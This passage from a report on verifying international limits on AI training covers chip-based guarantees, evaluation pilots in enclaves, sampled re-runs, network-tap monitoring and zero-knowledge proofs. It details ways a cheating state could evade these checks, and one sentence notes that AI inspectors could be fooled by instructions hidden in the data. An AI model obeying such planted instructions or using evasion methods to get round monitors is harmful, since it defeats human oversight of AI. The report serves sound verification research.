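The main obstacle is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to build the hardware into all leading chips, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the study was written, the full 3.7 to 7.9 years would end between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding the processor to existing servers, for example by replacing the card that connects a server to the network, would be quicker,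 but a retrofitted part might be easier to bypass.

Petrie and colleagues have also given up some of the privacy in the original idea, under which authorities would not even know where the chips were. They now expect early devices to need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of the devices' owners and locations.

### Two pilots with commercial chips

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested confidential computing for AI evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small, publicly available language model that stood in for its own, and the institute provided the questions, which were five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset.

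The calculation ran in an enclave on a rented Microsoft machine with an Nvidia H100. A researcher first wrote the evaluation code using dummy versions of the model and the questions. Both organisations then read the code, checked the enclave's signed report and approved the job. They sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the code, returned the result to the researcher, and shut down.

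Neither organisation had to give the other its files, but both could read all of the code, and the model's architecture was fully visible. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computing and moving data took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the job while on a call together.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a calculation and run it without swapping files. It did not test whether the protections could withstand an attack. There was nothing to steal because the model and the data were public, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

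In a second pilot, which used real secrets, two outside groups tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, using unpublished prompts that Google couldn't see. The groups were the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind announced the pilot on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026).

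The 2026 technical report by Trask and colleagues describes three gaps. Google could not rewrite its model's code using only open-source parts in the time available, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system because the builds require private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report. That may be acceptable between partners, but in a treaty the prover would be checking itself.

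Both pilots tested finished models on a small scale, which is much easier than certifying a training run. The second used a single H100, whereas the training run in the example above uses 100,000. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still described large confidential clusters as the next step. According to the first pilot's report, the timing of messages between many enclaves could also leak information about a model.

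The slowdown appears to be small, but the evidence is thin. Both pilots cite a figure of less than 5 per cent, which would add at most about a day to the 20-day run, and neither measured it. The 2026 report takes the figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post.

Confidential computing is spreading to more AI chips. The H100 was the first GPU to support it, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), and Baker and colleagues list Google, Graphcore and China's Huawei among the other companies that have built or announced versions. For AI chips without this feature, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes linking the chip to an enclave on an ordinary processor. NIST, the US standards agency, is collaborating with OpenMined on AI evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

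### Who holds the root key

Confidential computing protects customers as long as the chip maker and the cloud provider do not collude against them. Hazy Research described this trust as "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", after Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. Hazy Research's demonstration also required trusting Microsoft, because Microsoft's machines ran closed-source code. Companies usually accept this risk, since a chip maker that betrayed one customer could lose all the others.

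The assumption is much weaker between rival states. Suppose an American data centre sends Beijing a certificate signed by an Nvidia chip. Nvidia, an American company, controls the keys that certify its chips and approve their firmware. If the US government forced it to, Nvidia could certify a key that belonged to no chip. An ordinary computer could then use that key to sign any statement about any training run. Beijing would find nothing wrong with the signature, and asking for another report would not help, because every report would depend on the same key.

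Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud operator can't target one victim by tampering with the secret firmware at the bottom of an enclave, because every user of the hardware has the same firmware. This reassures a bank or a hospital more than a state, since a manufacturer can make a chip for one country's market.

The problem changes with the owner and the maker of the chips.

| Data centre | Chips | The difficulty |
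|---|---|---|
| American | American | Beijing can't be sure that the certificates are true |
| Chinese | Chinese | Washington can't be sure that the certificates are true |
| Chinese | American | Beijing may fear that the chips leak secrets or obey foreign commands |

The first two cases are failures of authentication, and the third is a failure of certification. American chips in a Chinese data centre would be the most convincing to Washington, though the data centre's staff would still have physical access to them.

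Beijing has already raised the fear in the third row. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to TRT World, the regulator's statement claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking, location and remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. The regulator also pointed to the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress that May, which would require location tracking in export-restricted AI chips (Quartz, *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*).

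Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors for remote access or control, in a statement quoted by CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. The Chinese regulator may also have had commercial or political motives, because the US government had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. The published accounts contain no technical evidence of a backdoor, but Nvidia's denial is also hard to check because outsiders can't examine the complete design.

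Some of the features Beijing objected to are close to what verification needs. A chip that proves to a foreign government what it has been running is a kind of tracking device, and a chip that stops without a foreign permit has a remote off switch. Petrie and colleagues hope that demand from American export controls will get the technology built, and recommend that those controls include location checks and chips that disable themselves after tampering. Developing the hardware this way might be quickest, but it would also give Beijing good reason to distrust it.

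### Making a chip that both sides could trust

Baker and colleagues outline how two rivals could depend less on the manufacturer. Revoking the old signing keys could let the verifier approve firmware in place of the manufacturer. The two sides could also work out the correct hashes together by simulating the start-up of a compliant machine, instead of accepting the manufacturer's list.

These steps still leave the circuits unchecked. To check them, inspectors would take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. They would have to confirm that the chip matches its declared design, and then that the design contains no hidden function. A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by stripping many copies at once, each to a different depth, or by scanning only the part that handles security.

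This would be easier if the security functions were in a small block of their own, but Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia's GPUs use a processor that also has other duties. If the existing chips proved unfit, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The manufacturer would also have to disclose designs it now keeps secret.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, lists three ways rivals could arrive at a design they accept: examine an existing one until they trust it, develop a new one together, or use redundant designs. Past work on trusted electronics for nuclear verification suggests that any of these could take a long time.

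Even a chip with no hidden functions would stay in the prover's building throughout its use. Researchers with physical access to commercial secure hardware have broken its protections, and a state would have far more time and money than they did.

### Does every layer have to hold?

To address these weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose an agreement that would not rely on chips alone. Each of their six layers is supposed to provide evidence independently, so a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that certificates and network taps each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and that whistleblowers have a 20 per cent chance. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, so the chance of detection is 80 per cent even though no single method is reliable.

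This is a good reason not to dismiss certificates for being imperfect, but the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Certificates and taps would not be independent if the same company made the chips in both, or if the same security service controlled access to both. Whistleblowers and foreign intelligence are more clearly separate from the hardware, so they are valuable even if they are unlikely to succeed.

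Layers of verification also reinforce each other only when they detect the same kind of violation. Baker and colleagues warn that a rational cheat will exploit whatever the verifier monitors least well. If certificates, taps and sensors all monitor declared data centres, and only satellites and informers look for hidden ones, better certificates will mostly push cheating into hidden sites.

Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, states could get around both the chip features and the external devices. They consider the layers that rely on people closer to ready. The external devices have one advantage over certificates, which depend on a root key. The verifier can buy the computers that analyse the devices' data from suppliers it trusts.

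## Re-running sampled work inside a sealed room

A verifier that doesn't trust the prover's chips can repeat some of their work on other computers and compare the results. Re-execution began as a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was designed to let the owner of a stolen model prove its claim. During training, the owner saves periodic copies of the weights (checkpoints) and records which data it used at each step. A checker picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the earlier one and sees whether it arrives at the later one. A thief has only the final weights, and Jia and colleagues argue that constructing a believable training history from those takes at least as much computation as training the model.

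Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for governments that want to check each other's training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) A complete re-run would need as much computation as the original and would expose everything the prover wants to hide. Shavit's scheme works on samples:

1. During training, the prover keeps a transcript, which contains the code and settings, the random seed, the data in the order it used them, and the checkpoints.
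2. It sends the verifier hashes of all these files.
3. The verifier picks segments of the run at random.
4. The prover loads the matching files into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust. The cluster has no connection to the outside and no lasting storage.
5. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports only "passed" or "failed".

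Small hardware differences cause two runs of the same training to produce different weights, so Shavit would accept a segment if the new weights are within a short distance of the recorded ones.

The transcript also has to describe the run that the chips actually carried out. In Shavit's proposal, each chip's firmware hashes the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes, and ask the prover for a transcript that leads to each one. For a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, Shavit estimates that inspecting about 60 chips a year out of 100,000, or about 6,000 out of ten million, would give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. These estimates hold only for a run that continues to at least twice the limit, because weights from before the limit don't prove a violation. To catch a run near 10^26, the verifier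 would have to plan for half that size and inspect more chips.

A prover could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would therefore require every run to begin from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. Jia and colleagues would also accept a run that starts from an existing model, as long as that model has its own valid proof.

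Later researchers found ways to fake records that passed the early checks. A state is a more dangerous forger than a thief because it knows the true history of its run and can use more computation on the fake than the run took. Shavit suggests making the prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. That doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own training data during training. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

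### How many segments to re-run

Suppose that a fraction f of the recorded segments are false, and that the verifier picks segments at random after the prover has committed to all of them. A single pick lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − f. If the verifier makes k picks, the chance that all of them land on honest segments is (1 − f)^k. The chance of picking at least one false segment is therefore

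1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 per cent of the segments are false and the verifier re-runs 300, the chance of including at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, as with the plutonium containers.

| Segments re-run | Chance of a hit if 1 per cent are false | Chance of a hit if 0.1 per cent are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 300 | 95 per cent | 26 per cent |
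| 1,000 | over 99.9 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 3,000 | practically 100 per cent | 95 per cent |

The number of segments that need checking doesn't depend on the total, so cutting the run into smaller pieces reduces the computation needed to check it. If the prover divides a run of 10^26 operations into 100,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10^23 operations, which 1,000 H100s could do in about nine days. With only 1,000 segments, checking 300 would mean repeating 30% of the run.

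However, small segments need more storage. For a model with a trillion weights, 100,000 checkpoints at two bytes per weight would fill 200,000 terabytes. If the prover can repeat its training exactly, it could keep one checkpoint in a hundred and recreate the others when the verifier asks for them.

A large violation is easier to find than a small one. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. To hide a run of 10^26 among other work, the prover would have to falsify about 8 per cent of its records, and a random sample of 36 records would have a 95 per cent chance of including a false one.

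The formula holds only if the verifier recognises every false segment it re-runs. If 1 per cent of segments are false and a good forgery passes half the time, 300 checks have only a 78 per cent chance of catching the prover.

### Accounting for all the chips' time

Re-running shows that declared work happened, but the verifier also needs to know that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could keep a register of all its jobs. The verifier would re-run a sample of them in a second data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then add up the chip time used by the confirmed jobs and show that too little remains for a forbidden run.

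The verifier has to keep a running total of leftover chip time because it can accumulate. Suppose the operator can account for 66 million of the 72 million chip-hours that 100,000 H100s provide in 30 days. The other 6 million are enough for about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is far below the limit in the example agreement, but twelve such months would add up to slightly more than 10^26.

Chips often do more work than a job needs, because they discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A prover could claim that its chips had repeated calculations when they had spent the time on something else, and a re-run of the declared job would still produce the right weights.

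Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop and a mutually trusted data centre one to six years. Their main reservation is that the prover has to bring its code and weights into the room. They write that in some futures these could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. They see more immediate promise in dividing chips into groups of about 128, with very slow connections between the groups. Such chips could answer users' text questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run, and the verifier would never need to see the code. Better methods for training across slow connections could remove this limit on training.

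The two researchers wrote their study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the study still lists trusted computing equipment among the problems that need research.

### Cankaya's design

Cankaya (2026), another MIRI researcher, proposes doing without a jointly trusted machine. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* builds on the earlier proposal to hash all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft and asks readers to point out mistakes, and nobody has built the system. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to hide a violation, and the verifier is a similar bloc that will steal weights and data if it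 can.

Cankaya wants records that identify every forward pass, which is one run of a model over its input, because he thinks totals of training compute aren't enough. The rules he has in mind would require AI systems to reason in a form that people can follow, let states use only approved models, and forbid uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. A verifier could learn very little about compliance with any of these from the number of operations spent on training. He asks whether this attempts too much, and for the example agreement it probably does, since that rule concerns only the size of training runs. But the records would also help confirm that chips declared as answering users were really doing so.

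Cankaya separates collecting the evidence from judging it. The data centre would group its servers into pods of up to a few hundred chips and put a network tap on every cable leaving a pod. An optical splitter made of fused glass fibres copies the light in the cable for the tap. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. It has no software that an attacker could alter, and it cannot distinguish packets that belong to a conversation from packets that belong to a file. It sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, the prover and the verifier each record when a hash arrives.

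The judging takes place in a sealed room inside the prover's data centre. Suppose a user sends a question to a model in a monitored pod.

1. The question enters through a tapped cable and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes both, together with everything else on the cable.
2. A splitter sends the hashes to both sides. The prover calculates them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
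3. The prover stores the traffic and adds an entry to a list of claims, the manifest. The entry might state that certain hashes belong to an answer from a certain model.
4. Months later, the verifier picks a stretch of hashes at random, long enough to contain whole files, and sends its choice into the room over a one-way link.
5. The prover supplies the stored traffic, the manifest entry and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
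6. At least three computers receive identical copies. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each one checks the traffic against the hashes, puts the question and answer back together, and runs the declared model again.
7. If the result matches, each computer applies the agreed rules, for example by checking whether the model is on the approved list.
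8. The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
9. The verdict passes through a device belonging to the prover, which turns the light signal into an electrical one and back again and can delay it by a random amount. This removes any message hidden in the light or the timing. Splitters return a copy to the verifier's computer, which checks that the device hasn't changed the verdict, and both sides receive the result.

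If there is no problem, the verifier might receive only the hashes it asked about. Otherwise, it learns which hashes belong to the suspicious data.

The check can also end early. If the stored traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed. If the re-run produces a different answer, the two sides have to find out whether the prover lied or something broke. If the computers disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the room, and the disagreement leads to an investigation. The investigation is necessary because the prover could otherwise block any unwelcome verdict by making its own computer disagree. The verifier could also abuse this rule, since each deliberate fault can send out one bit of secret information. Cankaya would have the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

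### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

The schemes of Shavit and of Scher and Thiergart both need computers that neither side has rigged. Cankaya advises researchers to give the search for such a machine a much lower priority, pointing out that nuclear specialists have tried for three decades without solving the problem of hidden tampering. In his design, each side has to trust only its own computer. The prover sees everything the verifier's computer sends and can stop it from leaking the weights. If the prover's computer approves a false record, the verifier's computer disagrees.

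Both sides need to inspect only the enclosures around the equipment and simple optical parts, such as the splitters and one-way links. An inspector can check fused glass under a microscope. Unlike the chips' signed certificates, the system doesn't rely on a manufacturer's secret key.

But a small computer simple enough to check can't run a large model quickly, so Cankaya would let it pass the work to a fast AI chip that nobody trusts. The small computer gives the chip the question and the model but withholds the recorded answer. Without that answer, a rigged chip can't fake a match.

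This depends on the three computers not sharing a flaw. If they used the same widely sold component, one hidden fault could affect them all, so they would need different suppliers and separately written software. They would still have to give identical verdicts, which Cankaya thinks is feasible because the verdicts are so short.

### Why a secret cheat is easier to stop

The system can deter cheating without making it impossible. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", a party that will cheat only if it expects to remain undetected. Cheating isn't worthwhile for such a party when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. Unlike an open attacker, which can keep trying after it fails, a covert adversary has to avoid detection every time. If hiding a training run carries a 5 per cent risk of exposure each day, the chance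 of exposure over 30 days is about 79 per cent.

The verifier can store the hashes and recheck them later with better software, so a cheater has to defeat future checks as well as present ones.

Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a copy of the whole system and practise in secret, so its first real attempt might be reliable. Deterrence also assumes that other governments would respond to a violation. Detection would not deter a state that had decided to leave the agreement openly, though the system would still show that the state had stopped supplying records.

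### Repeating a calculation exactly

Cankaya's design works best if a re-run gives exactly the same result, bit for bit. AI chips make this difficult because they round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. At 32-bit precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Baker and colleagues list this among six obstacles to repeating AI work exactly. GPUs often run faster if they can add numbers in whatever order the numbers become available, so the same job can give slightly different results from run to run. The number of requests a chip processes together in a batch also affects the result. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running whole batches instead of single requests.

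A dishonest prover can exploit small differences that the verifier has to accept. Suppose the verifier can't tell which of two words the model should have produced at one position in a hundred. The prover could send out one hidden bit at each such position through its choice of word. It could also run slightly altered software or slip undeclared requests into a batch.

The test results for answering requests are encouraging. A separate paper by Cankaya, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), reports that two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, gave repeatable results without settings that slow the chips down, as long as the record contained the right details and the software avoided operations whose order depends on chance. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs,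 so that a checker doesn't need the same chip as the prover. The rounding errors then become useful evidence, because a prover that declared one chip or batch size and used another would produce the wrong errors. The program is a proof of concept that has been demonstrated on a model with four billion weights and isn't yet efficient.

For training, *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports tests on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. The researchers used arithmetic that always rounds the same way, and they exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training. However, an earlier version of their checking program, which lacked one of the later version's tests, accepted two forged records.

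Neither result settles the most important case for the example agreement, a first training run spread over tens of thousands of chips. Those chips constantly combine one another's results, so the order of additions has many more chances to vary.

Exact repetition also requires very thorough records. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what to record, including the versions of the model and every layer of software, the type and arrangement of the chips, the order of requests, and the contents of the cache of earlier calculations. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee a match. Cankaya lists only five items, and of those, only the batch size changes while the model is running. If exact repetition in a busy data centre requires something closer to the longer list, honest provers will fail more checks than he expects.

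### Taps and memory wipes

The evidence for the physical equipment is much thinner. Network taps are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network, and telephone companies use taps for lawful surveillance. But Cankaya reports no measurements from a tap built to withstand a hostile government. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared the available technologies and is investigating whether passive splitters work at the signal speeds of the fastest cables inside AI clusters.

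A tap for a treaty would also need an "active warden", a device that rewrites packet headers and timing to remove hidden messages. The most advanced one that Cankaya knows of runs on a programmable switch. He thinks a treaty would probably need one in fixed hardware, which is harder to tamper with, and nobody has made one.

Taps record only data that moves, so a prover could keep an undeclared model in a pod's memory and work on it there. To rule this out, the verifier could fill the memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces within a short deadline. A pod that had kept a model would not have room for all the random data and would have to fetch the missing pieces from another machine, which takes one or two millionths of a second instead of about a tenth of a millionth.

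Cankaya estimates, from calculations rather than tests, that wiping a whole pod's main memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its drives would take hours. He describes Amodo's first wiping experiments as early work. As far as he knows, nobody has shown that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing alone.

The verifier could then compare the declared work with what the pod can hold and calculate. Exact re-runs would help because they reveal how the chips carried out a job, including the batch size. This might narrow the gap that Scher and Thiergart found between declared and actual operations. Cankaya writes that other researchers are working on such accounting but haven't published it.

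### Traffic that nobody can explain

In principle, the verifier should be able to recalculate everything that leaves a pod from what went in. But real data centre networks also carry engineers' remote sessions, file transfers and messages that coordinate the servers. Cankaya doesn't know how much of the traffic is of these kinds and asks readers how much of it operators could make explainable. Even if only 1 per cent of the traffic on a cable carrying 100 gigabits a second were unexplained, it could move the weights of a trillion-weight model, about two terabytes, in four and a half hours.

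Training is harder to monitor than answering requests. A pod that answers questions needs to send out little more than text, but chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. The verifier would have to put its boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the very fast cables inside it, probably by randomly sampling the light they carry. Cankaya's trace covers a single request to a finished model. The example agreement concerns training, but the paper works out that case in much less detail.

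A prover could also bypass the cables by sending signals through radio waves, sound or the power supply. Cankaya recommends using filters, enclosures and jamming to keep these hidden channels below about a kilobit a second, since blocking them completely is much harder. That is far too slow for large-scale training, but it could carry about 60 words or parts of words a second, enough for a prover to secretly query an approved model.

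Sampling is also poor at catching small violations of this kind. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs answer about 17 billion requests a day. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the requests broke the rules. Well over 100 million forbidden requests a day could still go undetected. Judging whether a request was forbidden is also uncertain. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, but a prover might fool them with instructions hidden in the data.

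### Honest faults that look like cheating

A check can fail because the prover lied, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip, or because the checking software misjudged an unusual case, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Cankaya warns that if governments can dismiss failures as malfunctions, cheats will use that excuse. But if governments treat every failure as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

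Suppose one honest record in 10,000 fails its re-run. A verifier that makes 300 checks a day would then see about 11 false alarms a year. Repeating the check would clear up a false alarm caused by a fault in the checking room, but not one caused by a fault during the original work, because the recorded answer itself would be wrong.

The verifier could ignore a single failure and investigate only when at least two of the 300 checks fail. An honest prover would trigger an investigation less than once in 2,000 rounds of checks. A prover with 1 per cent false records would trigger one 80 per cent of the time, down from 95 per cent when one failure is enough. This only works if both sides know the normal rate of honest faults, but a prover has a reason to exaggerate that rate. Cankaya therefore wants extensive testing before an agreement begins, and an agreed series of steps in which the prover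 discloses more and more until the cause of a failure is clear. He does not specify the steps.

### Guards and inspectors on site

The system relies on physical control of the data centre instead of trust in the chips. Someone has to monitor who enters and which machines they touch, and guard the cables and the perimeter. Inspectors have to check random samples of the optical parts and seals. Otherwise, the prover could run an extra cable around a tap, or the verifier could swap a device for one that leaks. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

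This would give a foreign government a lot of access to a building that might also serve the prover's armed forces. The demonstration at Sarov, where the American observers stayed outside the secure area, suggests such access would be hard to negotiate.

Cankaya aims for equipment that costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and takes weeks or months to install. Several of the components don't exist yet. He would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became cheap enough.

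The room needs the strictest protection because it holds weights and users' data next to computers that the verifier controls. A hidden channel of a kilobit a second may be tolerable for the prover's servers, but Cankaya writes that in the room even a leak of a few bits could matter. The room might be as small as three racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data centre. But if every data centre has its own room, secrets could leak from many places. Sharing a room between several data centres would reduce that number, but the prover would then have to send its weights and its users' data out of the building.

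## Zero-knowledge proofs of a training run

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for Cankaya's sealed room. The weights, data and code could stay with the prover, and the verifier would receive only a short file that a laptop can check. The obstacle is still the computation needed to generate the proof, and nobody has produced one for a large training run. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a deployable proof of concept could be about three years away if the prover covers only random samples of its run.

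### From a calculation to a proof

To prove that a calculation was done correctly, the prover first rewrites it as a list of small equations called constraints. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input x by a weight w and adds a second weight b. Its constraints are t = w × x and y = t + b. If x is 5, w is 3 and b is 2, then t is 15 and y is 17. The verifier may know the input and the output, while w, b and t stay secret. The proof shows that the prover knows secret values that satisfy both constraints. Many pairs of weights turn 5 into 17, so the prover also commits to w and b beforehand, which ties the proof to one model.

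A large model needs trillions of such constraints. The verifier can't check them one by one, so proof systems use random tests that a false calculation almost never passes. Freivalds' algorithm is a simple test of this kind for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a language model. To check that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r.

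If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). When r is (1, 2), both sides of the test equal (63, 143). If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the right side would equal (63, 145). For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 4.4 trillion steps and the test about 800 million.

Proof systems for large models mostly use a related method called sumcheck, which lets the verifier check a sum of a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers. Exponentials and similar functions would need many constraints to compute directly, so the prover takes their values from an agreed table and proves that every value it used is in the table. The prover can derive the random numbers by hashing its own messages, which turns the exchange into a single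 file.

All of this depends on exact arithmetic. Proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around on a clock. AI chips use floating-point numbers and round the results, so A × (B × r) and C × r can differ even when the prover is honest. Most systems avoid the problem by converting the model to whole numbers, but then they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips ran.

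### Why proving costs so much more than computing

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) trace the computational overhead of these proofs to four causes. The first is that AI chips have circuits built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, and a single 256-bit multiplication takes many smaller ones.

The second is the amount of data. A proof has to account for every intermediate value, including those used in training to calculate how to adjust each weight. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights took about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. It fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handled one layer at a time.

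The prover then has to commit to these values, which means encoding and hashing them. With one common method, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a statement about them takes 463 seconds on a fast server processor, although the numbers fill only about 1.1 gigabytes. If the data don't fit in a chip's memory, the prover also has to keep moving them in and out.

Checking a proof is much cheaper, and usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds.

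### Proofs for real models

Researchers have made quick progress on proofs of inference, which show that a certain model produced a certain output, but slower progress on proofs of training. The table combines figures from Xia and colleagues, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT* and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, by Xing et al. (2025).

| System | What it proves | Model | Reported proving time |
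|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One output | GPT-2, 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One forward pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| Attestable | Generated text | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second |
| zkDL | One training update | 10 million weights | Under a second |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image model | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
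| VFT | One fine-tuning step | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |

The developers used different hardware and security levels, so the times are not directly comparable. Attestable's figure comes from the company's blog and has not been peer-reviewed. If it is accurate, proofs of inference have gone from taking an hour for a small model to running at a usable speed for a fairly large one within a few years.

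The fine-tuning results are still some way from proving a real training run. VeriLoRA and VFT use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones, so the prover can commit to the original weights once and reuse that commitment at every step. This doesn't work for pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, where a model learns from a huge body of text and every weight changes at every step.

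Xia and colleagues also ran several of these systems. VeriLoRA took 253 seconds to prove one training step on 2,048 tokens for a model with 7 billion weights. The step itself takes about 0.02 seconds, so the proof took roughly 11,000 times as long. With 64 tokens the ratio was about 5,000. VeriLoRA's developers had reported around 1,000.

Their tests found a different kind of problem in the public release of zkLLM. The program did not tie its proofs to the values of the weights, so a proof still passed after someone changed them. The fault was in the code rather than the mathematics, but a treaty would depend on the code. They also cite an attack in which a provider chooses the weights of a large model so that it calculates no more than a small one would. The proof is still valid because the provider did run the declared model. This would cheat a customer who had paid for a large model, but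 it matters less for a limit on training, where a cheating developer would want its run to look smaller than it was.

*zkLLMPoT* proves a property of the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The prover commits to the model's weights, the verifier then chooses some text, and the prover proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. The method could support a rule about what a model can do, but a test score doesn't show how many operations the training used.

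### What it would cost to prove a whole run

Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs were impractical for large training runs, and noted that existing proofs do not hide a model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues estimated the cost of such proofs at about 5 × 10^5 times the cost of training.

Proving a $100 million run would therefore cost $50 trillion, more than a year's output of the US economy. Proving a 30-day run on the same chips would take about 41,000 years. Even if the ratios measured for VeriLoRA applied to pre-training, which is harder to prove, the cost for the $100 million run would still be between $500 billion and $1.1 trillion.

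Faster hardware alone is unlikely to close a gap of this size soon. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty designs for speeding up proofs, and only three had been tried on an AI model, in each case an image network. Speeding up one part of the calculation also tends to leave another part as the bottleneck. One design made sumcheck about eight times faster but made the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

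### Proving samples instead

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the estimate for existing methods and propose a different one. The prover trains its model on ordinary chips, commits to what they do, and proves only the parts that the verifier later picks. Xing et al. describe earlier schemes that proved randomly chosen training steps, but those were for far smaller models. The new design works as follows:

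1. The prover writes a specification of one complete training step. It lists the model's layers, the number formats, the order of the data and the way the chips exchange results. The specification stays secret.
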